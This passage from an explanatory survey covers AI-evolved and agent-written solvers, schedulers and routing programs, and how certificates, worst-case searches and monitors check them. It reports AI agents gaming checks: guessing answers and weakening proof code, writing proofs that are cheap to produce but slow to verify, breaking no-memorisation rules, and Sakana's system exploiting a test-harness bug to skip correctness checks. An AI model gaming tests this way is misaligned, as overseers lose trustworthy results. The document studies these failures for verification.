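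Over the whole process, the system dropped 4 versions that failed the tests of their answers or proofs, 11 that crashed on some of the 400 formulas, and 9 that were much slower than before. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

They then ran their best solvers and the top two solvers from the 2025 competition on that year's formulas, which the agents had never seen.

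| Solver | Solved in the runs by Yu and colleagues | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION versions | 347, 345 and 344 | Not entered |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (first place) | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public (second place) | 331 | 321 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to hardware. The team behind AE-Kissat-MAB had used a language model to optimise an existing solver, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, so Yu and colleagues are not quite right to call the 2025 winners human-designed. Kissat-public is therefore the better baseline for human design, and the best SATLUTION version solved 16 more formulas than Kissat-public.

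AE-Kissat-MAB won because it solved more of the formulas that have solutions, 173 to Kissat-public's 163 in the official results. The totals imply that Kissat-public was slightly ahead on formulas without a solution, 158 to 154.

### What the agents tried without fixed rules

Besides the gate, Yu and colleagues gave the agents written rules, which for example required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and prohibited special treatment of individual formulas. In an early run of 20 cycles without these rules, 7 cycles failed and another 8 produced much slower solvers. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable. Other edits weakened the code that produces the proofs. These shortcuts often failed the checks of solutions and proofs, but before the researchers introduced the two-stage gate, each such mistake wasted at least an hour and a half of computing because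 it showed up only after a full benchmark run.

The researchers also withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33, to keep the agents from finding odd ways to improve it. Until then the agents mainly saw how many formulas a version had solved, and they concentrated on formulas without a solution. Once they saw PAR-2, they worked on finding solutions faster. The checks guaranteed correct answers under both scores, but the score influenced what the solvers became good at.

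When SATLUTION ran fully automatically, it often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors, and people had to step in. In the later stages, people also chose the general strategy and left the programming to the agents. The whole project cost less than $20,000, mostly for computing time.

### Correct answers from a method nobody can explain

By the end, the code had grown by more than 10,000 lines. For each version, the agents had to write down what they expected to improve, what they changed and what happened. Their notes and rules came to 27,593 lines, more than twice the 12,774 lines of solver code they changed. Yet Yu and colleagues could not determine which changes made the solvers better, because the changes depended on one another so closely that removing one to measure its effect was impractical.

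They do describe some of the solvers' techniques. One is vivification, a known way to shorten clauses. Using it aggressively helped to prove formulas unsatisfiable but slowed down the search for solutions, so later versions adjusted the amount of vivification during the search according to how much it was helping. An expert would recognise most of these ideas, so the solvers are less mysterious than the packing rule c14. But recognising the techniques is not enough to explain why this combination solves 16 more formulas than Kissat-public, or to predict which formulas it will do badly on. Outside researchers cannot easily investigate either question, since Green and colleagues describe SATLUTION as closed-source.

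This matters less for a chip designer using a SAT solver than it would for someone using a packing rule. If the solver's method fails on an unfamiliar kind of formula, the solver runs out of time or produces a proof that the checker rejects. The designer can see either failure and switch to another solver. A packing rule can fail without any such sign because a wasteful packing is still valid, whereas a correct SAT answer cannot be of poor quality. The designer still cannot know in advance how long the next formula will take to solve.

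### Hundreds of solvers that nobody has to read

Green and colleagues took the idea further by making specialized solvers instead of general ones. They had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas (sets with a common origin). Each agent worked with 80 per cent of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. On average, a solver took an hour and a half to produce and cost $37.

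Many of these solvers first identify the problem that the formula encodes. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because they require more rooks than the rows can hold. The selected solvers, three for each family, contain nearly 500,000 lines of code. The researchers used language models to sort the solvers by technique.

They also ran the best solver for each family on all the other families. Most of the solvers declined to answer. The checkers rejected an answer in only seven combinations of solver and family. Six of these rejections were of valid proofs and came from a bug in dpr-trim, one of the unverified programs that fill in details. The seventh exposed a real error in the solver for a family about routing on chips. That solver read long lines in blocks of 64 kilobytes and lost a minus sign if it fell exactly at the end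 of a block. It then read "not x" as "x" and solved the wrong formula. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a bug, and nobody had suspected it before the checker caught it.

Certificates could not replace all other supervision. Green and colleagues had forbidden the agents to memorise individual formulas, among other things. They audited the record of every run, found seven that broke the rules and repeated those runs. A checker would not detect memorisation, because a memorised answer can be correct, but memorisation would make the solver look faster than it will be on new formulas.

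### The 2026 competition

According to its *Competition Tracks* page, the 2026 SAT Competition requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers in the main track. Solvers that use techniques without certificates can enter an experimental track, where they win an award only if they outperform one of the top three main-track solvers. AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers have their own sub-tracks and awards. They follow the same rules but cannot win the regular prizes.

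The separation depends partly on what entrants declare. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026), for example, states that the code has not been AI-tuned and contains no lines written by autonomous AI. A certificate is equally convincing whoever wrote the solver, so the sub-tracks serve only to keep the contest fair.

The overall winner of the main track was satsuma-iter+kissat, which pairs the solver Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula. Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from over a hundred of their early specialists won "the SAT track". They probably mean the ranking for formulas that have solutions, since they list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner.

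### What checking costs

Writing and checking proofs takes time, memory and disk space. In 2025, checking a proof took roughly as long as finding it, according to Codel and colleagues. Proofs in the LRAT format, which lists the clauses needed for each step, are much faster to check. Some large proofs caused memory problems on machines with 30 gigabytes of RAM.

To measure the effect on speed, Green and colleagues compared their specialists with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on each family's training formulas. The table gives the ratio of the PAR-2 scores, so 12 means the specialist's score was 12 times better.

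| | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 189 families | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Families with a ratio of at least 100 | 27% | 14% |
| The family `purdom-instances` | 917 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the agent had found a quick way to write proofs that take very long to check. When checking time is counted, the specialist did worse than the general solver. Anyone who trains or evolves a solver should include checking time in its score, because otherwise the search may just move work from the solver to the checker.

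Checking is harder still when many solvers work together. Mallob, a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs solvers on many cores and lets them exchange the clauses they derive, so a proof has to combine the reasoning of all of them. Mallob's "Safe" version avoids writing one enormous proof file by having each solver pass its steps to a checker that runs alongside it. Each checker attaches a cryptographic signature to the clauses it has confirmed, and the other checkers accept a shared clause only if its signature is valid. At the end, another program confirms the signature on the final result.

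SAtRes, the developers' research group, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the "Quick" version of Mallob won the parallel track by solving 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores. The runner-up solved 282. The "Safe" version, which checks its work in real time, was "significantly weaker overall". Checking alone may not explain the gap, because the two versions also use different solvers. Safe relies on CaDiCaL, which can supply the necessary proof steps, while Quick uses Kissat and extra programs that simplify the formula first.

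Outside competitions, many users run SAT solvers without proof logging and trust the answers. Green and colleagues tried their method in five real systems, including tools for verifying circuits and software, and found that this practice is common in such systems.

### Contests that leave some answers unchecked

The SAT Competition does not require proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers in its parallel track, where solvers only have to supply variable values for formulas that have a solution. The fastest solver in the 2026 parallel track therefore did not have to prove its "unsatisfiable" answers. The Karlsruhe group has since developed PalRUP, a format for producing and checking proofs in parallel, which could make it practical to require proofs in this track too.

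The yearly competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1, has a track where solvers may break some constraints for a penalty. The PB Competition's results page, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer in this track "is not reliable". The organisers check such an answer only by looking at whether another solver found a solution. If a solution exists but the other solvers all miss it or fail to finish, the wrong answer goes unnoticed. The competition for neural-network verifiers has the same weakness.

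### Proofs that an answer is the best one

Proof logging has spread from yes-or-no questions to optimisation, which brings it closer to problems such as finding routes and packings. VeriPB is a proof format and toolchain based on inequalities, and CakePB is its formally verified checker. To show that an answer is optimal, the solver first records the answer and its objective value (the number to be minimised). The checker then requires any further answer to have a lower value, and the rest of the proof shows that no such answer exists.

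Suppose a ward has three nurses, and at least one of every two must be on duty. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for a nurse on duty and 0 otherwise. The constraints are

$$a+b\ge 1,\qquad b+c\ge 1,\qquad a+c\ge 1.$$

A solver finds a rota with two nurses on duty. Is there one with fewer? The proof takes four steps:

1. Record the rota $a=b=1$, $c=0$. Any better one must satisfy $a+b+c\le 1$.
2. Add up the three constraints to get $2a+2b+2c\ge 3$.
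3. Divide by 2 to get $a+b+c\ge 1.5$. The left side is a whole number, so it is at least 2.
4. This contradicts $a+b+c\le 1$, so two nurses is the minimum.

A neural solver or an evolved program could propose the rota in the first step, and a conventional solver with proof logging could supply the other steps. The conventional solver may not finish on hard instances.

The proofs can also be very large. For 2026, the PB Competition planned to give sequential solvers one hour per instance, allow up to 100 gigabytes for each proof, and give VeriPB five hours to check it. The solvers in the PB Competition (2026) produced more than 5 terabytes of proofs, of which the organisers counted 700 gigabytes as useful.

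### When the proofs are harder to write than the solver

The agents in SATLUTION started from solvers that already produced proofs. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an agent write an SMT solver almost from scratch. SMT extends SAT to statements about things like numbers or equality. This solver handles equations such as $x=y$ and functions assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The agent, Claude Code, wrote all the code except for an existing SAT solver that it used as a component.

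The solver initially ignored "and", "or" and "not", and at one stage it reported some solvable formulas as unsatisfiable. The researchers had the agent write a program that generates random formulas and compares the solver's answers with those of an established solver, a technique called fuzzing. The solver eventually handled 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two leading SMT solvers, but it was often slower.

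The agent also found a shortcut for some of the benchmarks, which consist of a chain of choices. In the first link, either $x_1=y_1=x_2$ or $x_1=z_1=x_2$. The other links have the same form, and the solver has to show that the first and last $x$ are equal. A chain of 20 links has more than a million combinations, and a standard solver tries them all. But both alternatives in the first link give $x_1=x_2$, and the same holds for every other link, so the solver does not need to try each combination. After the researchers described the difficulty, the agent wrote a step that looks for equations common to both alternatives, and the solver could then settle these problems instantly.

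Getting the solver to prove its answers was probably the hardest part of the project. Janota and Olšák asked for proofs in Lean, the proof checker that had accepted the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. The agent had trouble judging which steps it had to spell out and which Lean could fill in. For the chain problems, the researchers eventually wrote an example proof by hand. Lean confirmed 285 of 4,169 attempted proofs, or about 7 per cent. In more than half of the other cases, Lean's automatic method could not complete a step, and most of the rest ran out of time. The researchers found no proof of a false statement, and they say that Lean is not particularly suited to this job. Most of the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers still rest on tests against other solvers.

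A second agent-written SMT solver, primo, which handles linear inequalities, has since overtaken the best established solvers in its category (Janota and Jakubův, 2026, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*). After automatic tuning, its PAR-2 score on the problems from the 2026 SMT competition was 13 per cent better than that of OpenSMT, a leading solver, in its default settings. The agent tested primo constantly by fuzzing, which does not confirm individual answers.

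Agents may be getting better at producing proofs. Later in 2026, agents wrote the specialists of Green and colleagues from scratch, and these specialists produce certificates in formats made for SAT solvers. The agents had documentation for the formats, could run the checkers while they worked, and were instructed to design the proof together with the algorithm instead of adding it afterwards.

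## Learned algorithms in working systems, and what their operators ask for

A SAT solver can give a proof with its answer. Companies also use learned algorithms for tasks that have no such proofs, such as assigning computing jobs to machines or planning the rounds of warehouse staff. The performance figures for these systems come from the companies themselves.

### Google's data-centre scheduler

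Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Jobs arrive over time, and each needs some processor capacity and some memory, so the task is bin packing with two kinds of capacity. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processor cores are idle. Engineers call such idle capacity stranded.

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the rule that ranks machines for each new job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free cores that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

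$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, though it also considers some other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 8 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 | 4 cores, 48 GB |
| 5 cores, 20 GB | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.60 | 1 core, 4 GB |
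| 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 cores, 4 GB |

The two fractions $m/c$ and $c/m$ add up to 2 if the job takes equal shares of cores and memory, and to more otherwise. The rule therefore favours machines whose free capacity has the same proportions as the job and, among those, the emptier ones. It ranks the machine with 16 cores last because the job would leave 12 cores with only 4 GB, and few other jobs could use them. Anyone can work this out from the formula, without the experiments that the packing rule c14 required. The names in the code are less helpful, because $c$ and $m$ are called "residuals" although they measure what the job takes, not what it leaves.

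During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. The researchers tested the winning rule on more recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements afterwards matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers computing resources that would otherwise be stranded, on average 0.7 per cent of the company's total. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Novikov and colleagues.

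Borg removes unsuitable machines before the rule ranks the rest, so a bad score cannot send a job to a machine that is too small. The rule's role is similar to that of the learned choice of splits in branch and bound, where mistakes make the search less efficient but don't make its answer wrong.

Google preferred the evolved rule to a neural network trained by reward. Novikov and colleagues write that the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they call essential for a mission-critical system. They give no figures for the network, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance, if any, Google would have given up for readable code. The 0.7 per cent is an average, so the rule could still do worse than the old one in some data centres or on some days.

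### A warehouse in Poland

FM Logistic has a warehouse in Poland with over 17,700 picking locations, where up to several dozen people at a time drive electric trucks to collect cartons. In *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*, Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) describe how the company used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing program. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic, and Nawalgaria works for Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve.

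The evaluator ran each candidate on 60 representative tours and measured the average distance travelled per item. A candidate lost points if it overloaded a truck, left out an order, assigned a box twice, let newer orders overtake older ones or took too long to compute. The winning program starts each tour in a dense cluster of items. It discards unsuitable orders with a quick filter and simulates distances only for the best remaining ones. If it cannot fill a truck efficiently around one starting point, it returns those orders to the pool for a later tour.

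The company reports that the new program, now in production, improves routing efficiency by 10.4 per cent over its previous best program, or more than 15,000 km less travel a year at full scale. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria do not say whether the 10.4 per cent was measured on the 60 tours used in the search or on later ones. The choice of tours could make a big difference, since c14 was excellent on the kind of list it had evolved on and very poor on others.

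Penalties during the search do not rule out an overloaded truck, so each tour still needs a feasibility check before the driver sets off.

### Newer deployments

Some of Google's other evolved programs are easier to check. One determines how to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which affects the speed of the calculation but not the mathematical operation. Novikov and colleagues evolved it on half of the matrix shapes they had collected from users and tested it on the other half. They report an average speed-up of 23 per cent. They also had AlphaEvolve edit the low-level code of an operation used in language models. During the search, a program compared the new code's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

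In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported further uses. In Google's database Spanner, an improved rule for merging stored files reduced the data written per request by 20 per cent. Changes to a neural network that plans power flows enabled it to find feasible settings in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. An operator who used this network would still need another method for the remaining cases.

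Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes early users. A director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, writes that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". The payment company Klarna praises "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Reviewers have little experience with such code, so they have to rely more on the benchmark.

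### Valid decisions that turn out badly

Borg has to place each job without information about later jobs, so a feasible placement can still turn out to be a poor one.

Suppose a computer handles requests in batches of two. Four requests arrive one after another, worth 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, and the computer has to accept or reject each one immediately. First come, first served accepts the first two and earns 9 points. A rule that rejects everything below 8 points accepts the last two and earns 19. But if no requests arrive after the second, this rule earns nothing, even though all its decisions were feasible and nobody could have known at the time that the rejections were mistakes.

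Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, found this failure in rules that a language model wrote for admitting requests to graphics processors. They searched for rules using records of two days of requests to Microsoft's cloud service, then tested the rules on five later days. The table compares the rules with a baseline of first come, first served. The last column covers the 5 per cent of request streams on which each rule did worst relative to that baseline.

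| What the search tried to improve | Average gain in value | Streams on which the rule did worse | Average change on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| The average, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| The result at the edge of the worst 5% | 12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
| The average of the worst 5% | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | +6.0% |
| No search (hand-designed rule) | 6.2% | None | +2.4% |

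The rules with the best averages lost mostly on short streams, where they waited for valuable requests that never came. c12 did worse than Best Fit on short lists for a similar reason. Adding difficult streams to the search did not help, because large gains on long streams still outweighed the losses.

Improving the average of the worst 5 per cent also brings a guarantee about the distance from the optimum, although nobody has to compute the optimum. For a stream of requests $I$, let $H(I)$ be the cost of the old rule, $H'(I)$ the cost of the new one and $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ the lowest possible cost. The difference between the rules is $\Delta(I)=H'(I)-H(I)$. Let $T(\cdot)$ denote the average of a quantity over its own worst 5 per cent of cases, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. Since $H'-\mathrm{OPT}=(H-\mathrm{OPT})+\Delta$,

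$$T(H'-\mathrm{OPT})\;\le\;T(H-\mathrm{OPT})+T(\Delta).$$

The inequality holds because the worst cases for a sum need not be the worst cases for each of its parts. If $T(\Delta)$ is negative, the new rule's largest gaps to the optimum are smaller on average than the old rule's. The new rule is then also better on average across all cases, because the average of $\Delta$ over all cases cannot exceed its average over the worst ones.

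To certify a finished rule, Karimi and colleagues ran it and the old rule on about 28,000 fresh workloads and calculated an upper limit for $T(\Delta)$ with 99 per cent confidence. The rule passed if this limit was negative. Across seven problems, 24 of 35 searches produced a rule that passed, but for one kind of bin packing none of the searches did. A certificate holds only for workloads like those in the sample, and someone has to work out by hand how much worse the new rule could ever be. In a test on placing servers, many rules took longer than allowed on new workloads.

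### Searching for the most damaging input

A sample of past workloads may not include a rare pattern that causes great damage. Worst-case search looks for such patterns directly. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, present MetaOpt, a tool developed largely at Microsoft that solves

$$\max_{x\in X}\;\big[\mathrm{OPT}(x)-H(x)\big].$$

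Here $X$ is the set of inputs that the user considers possible, $\mathrm{OPT}(x)$ is the best possible result, and $H(x)$ is the heuristic's result. Higher numbers are better.

They applied it to demand pinning, a hand-designed rule that Microsoft used to route data between its sites. The rule sends every small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the large ones. Suppose the shortest path from site 1 to site 3 goes through site 2, over links that can carry 100 units each. A longer path through sites 4 and 5 can carry 50. Customers want to send 50 units from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2 and 100 from 2 to 3. If 50 counts as small, demand pinning sends the first demand through site 2. This leaves room for only 50 units of each of the other two demands, so the network carries 150 units. If the small demand took the longer path, the network could carry all 250.

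MetaOpt finds such cases in large networks by turning the search into a single optimisation problem. The solver can choose the traffic and the optimal routes together, since both choices increase the gap. If it could also choose the heuristic's routes freely, it would pick worse routes than the heuristic really produces. MetaOpt therefore adds constraints that only the heuristic's real result satisfies. Demand pinning routes the large demands with a linear program, so duality can supply these constraints. The routes must be feasible, the numbers $y$ that give a bound must be feasible, and the routes must achieve exactly that bound. Only routes that are optimal for the linear program satisfy all three.

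But the traffic is unknown too, so the constraints contain products of unknowns, which are hard for solvers. MetaOpt can avoid this by allowing each demand only a few values, such as zero, the pinning threshold and the maximum. It also divides large networks into clusters.

On a network with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found traffic for which demand pinning fell short of the optimum by 33.9 per cent of the network's total link capacity. The shortfall was still 33.4 per cent when the search was limited to realistic traffic, in which large demands are local. Small demands between distant sites caused the shortfall by using up capacity on many links. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the rule to pin small demands only between sites that are close together. In one setting, this reduced the largest shortfall they could find by a factor of 12.5.

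MetaOpt returns one bad input, and the engineer has to work out what went wrong. For the First Fit rule, it found four items that take up 1, 49, 51 and 51 per cent of a bin. They fit into two bins, but First Fit puts the two smallest together and then needs a separate bin for each of the others. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that looks for whole regions of such inputs and shows where the heuristic's decisions differ from the optimal ones.

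### Testing evolved programs in the same way

Demand pinning is short and hand-designed, and people could describe it to MetaOpt mathematically. Evolved programs are harder to describe this way. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) used MetaOpt and XPlain to guide a search called Robusta, which evolves a separate rule for each region where demand pinning performs badly. In one region, a few large demands share links with many small ones, and the new rule serves the large ones first. An operator can switch to the rule that suits the current traffic, or run several and keep the best result.

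On a network of 20 nodes, Robusta's largest gap was 0.5 per cent of demand pinning's, while rules from FunSearch reached 14 per cent. The researchers therefore claim that Robusta's worst case is 28 times better than FunSearch's. However, they chose the test inputs because demand pinning handles them badly, and the new rules may have different weaknesses. The researchers could not use MetaOpt to search for these because the language models they tried could not write the necessary mathematical descriptions. On a network of 196 nodes, a rule designed on a smaller network reduced the largest gap only from 46 to 27 per cent.

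The web page for Microsoft's *Robusta* project lists measuring the gap between a finished rule and the optimum as an open problem. A newer tool, MetaEase, can analyse code directly, but Karimi and colleagues reported in 2026 that tools of this kind need minutes to hours even for small instances. Results on small instances also may not carry over to large ones. In one packing problem, rules that a search had tuned against the worst small cases did worse than the old rule on 11 per cent of large workloads, compared with 0.08 per cent for rules tuned on the worst 5 per cent of ordinary workloads. Even if a long search finds no large gap, one may still exist.

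Comparing an evolved program with the one it is supposed to replace is easier, since this requires only running both. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to look for valid workloads on which evolved programs did worse than the originals. In 30 programs for tasks such as scheduling and data placement, the agents found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 of these, the evolved program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it crashed or returned an invalid result, and in 6 its answer was worse.

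One original program used a simple 45-line rule to place language models on graphics processors. The evolved version had 456 lines and tried many orders, swaps and moves, so its running time grew much faster with the number of processors. A scheduler using it could still be computing when demand changes again. Zhou and colleagues then penalised such weaknesses during the search. The final programs avoided them, but the gains shrank, and some programs ended up close to the human original. Some of the earlier gains had apparently come at the expense of things the benchmark did not measure.

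### Handing control to a simpler method

An operator who cannot rule out bad decisions in advance can still limit the harm from them. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a design that pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A monitor lets the complicated controller act only while the simple one could still take over in time.

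Let $S$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor allows the complicated controller's action only if every state that action could lead to is also in $S$. Otherwise the simple controller acts, and it keeps the system in $S$ by definition. A system that starts in $S$ therefore never leaves it, whatever the complicated controller outputs.

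For example, a driverless warehouse truck moving at 3 m/s that can brake at 1.5 m/s² needs 3²/(2 × 1.5) = 3 m to stop. If the monitor checks the way ahead ten times a second, the truck travels 0.3 m between checks. At this speed, the monitor has to apply the brakes as soon as an obstacle is within 3.3 m, because if it waited until a collision looked certain, it would be too late to stop.

A monitor can also limit financial losses. In the example with batches of two, it can track what first come, first served would have earned, and allow a rejection only if it leaves the learned rule no more than 4 points behind that total. The patient rule may then reject the request worth 4 but must accept the one worth 5. If all four requests arrive, the rule earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, compared with 19 without the monitor and 9 for first come, first served. If the requests stop after the second, it earns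 5 points instead of none.

This limit holds for every learned rule and every stream, provided that each request takes one place. While first come, first served still has room, the learned rule has accepted no more requests than first come, first served has, so the learned rule also has room and the monitor can make it accept. Once first come, first served is full, its total stops growing. The argument fails if requests differ in size, because the learned rule may have left too little space for a request that first come, first served could still accept. In general, taking over from a learned rule halfway can be worse than using the simple method from the start. A strict monitor also gives up much of the learned rule's advantage. The best-performing rules of Karimi and colleagues already limited how many requests they rejected early on.

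### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has had a standard practice for monitors of this kind, ASTM F3269, since 2017. Certifying the learned component itself is harder. Developers of conventional aircraft software show which written requirement each part of the code fulfils, but nobody can do this for individual weights in a neural network.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, has worked on the problem since 2019. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee analyses why existing standards are not reliable enough for certifying safety-critical AI. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish ED-324/ARP6983, their new standard for systems with machine learning, in June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

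The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules at the same time. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) calls its approach human-centred, risk-based and oriented to a system's whole life cycle. EASA invited public comments on its main proposal, which contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

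EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms for this work and bases it on the agency's earlier guidance for machine learning. In that guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the training data represent them. Developers also have to test the trained model on separate data, provide explanations that suit the people who need them, and monitor the system in use. Proofs of fixed properties, such as those for the aircraft system ACAS Xu, could form part of the evidence. EASA also recognises that people may not be able to understand a model fully, and that developers may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

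The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. If these categories applied to route planning, the first rules would cover LEHD, which learned from optimal tours, but not AM and POMO, which learned from rewards. An evolved program is ordinary source code, so its developers could try to certify it like other software. They would then have to justify every part of it, which would be difficult because evolved programs often contain lines that are there for no reason.

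### Rudin and London on unexplained methods

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against adding explanations to a black box, a model that people cannot understand. An explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For example, a short list of rules based on age and criminal record predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

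The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore wants regulators to ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and thinks requiring an explanation could deprive patients of better decisions.

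Borg's rule supports Rudin's proposal, since by Google's account the readable rule also performed better than the neural network. So does the simple packing rule that beat c12 and c14. But her proposal doesn't settle what to do if the interpretable method performs worse. In the tests on graphics processors, the hand-designed rule gained 6.2 per cent, while the best cautious evolved rules gained 12.3 per cent. For SAT solvers, the case for insisting on an interpretable method is weak, because a checker can confirm every answer.

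London's standard resembles the certificates of Karimi and colleagues, with the old rule as the control group and thousands of workloads in place of patients. The certificate is valid only for the conditions tested. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because workloads can change much faster than human bodies. A drug that worked last year will probably work this year, but a new customer can change a data centre's workload overnight. London would not approve c14 for lists unlike those it was tested on, but c14's users could not tell which differences mattered, whereas c12's users could.

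Both authors were mainly concerned with decisions about individual people, who may deserve a reason when they are refused bail or given a diagnosis. Borg's decisions are about which machine should run a computing job, so they don't need to be explained individually. But the engineers who maintain Borg need to understand its rule, because they will have to change it when Google buys different machines or its jobs start to need more memory.

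## Reports of checks that were wrong or exploited

Certificates, benchmark scores and monitors all depend on programs that can be wrong. A small fault becomes serious if a search uses the faulty program as its evaluator. A candidate's score is its true quality plus the evaluator's error, and the search keeps the candidates with the highest scores. Suppose an evaluator greatly overrates one program in 100,000. Someone who writes ten programs by hand will probably never notice, but a search that tries a million will find about ten overrated programs and rank them above all the others.

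Evolutionary search makes this worse. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can become the parent of many later ones, which spreads the exploit and wastes the rest of the search. Researchers have long known about such exploits, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls reward hacking.

A check can fail because it has a bug, tests only a sample of the inputs, or tolerates numerical error, or because the formal problem leaves out something important.

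### Bugs in the checker

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that writes and evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory fault in the test program, which "in a number of cases, allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Sakana made the test program more robust, but the faulty results were already public. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with the fastest legitimate ones in Sakana's archive of about 30,000. On each of 59 problems,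 the researchers had to reject any archived kernel that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and move on to the next fastest.

A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and when memory is short, a rule decides which of them to keep. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for such rules. The evaluator did not check how many results a rule kept, and the search produced programs that exceeded the memory budget. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and tested them again. Another run produced a second exploit at iteration 1,264, so they discarded that program and reported the one from iteration 1,073.

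Even proof checkers have had bugs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a program called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel did not check one part of certain nested definitions, where the proof had an invalid expression. Three days after the disproof was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

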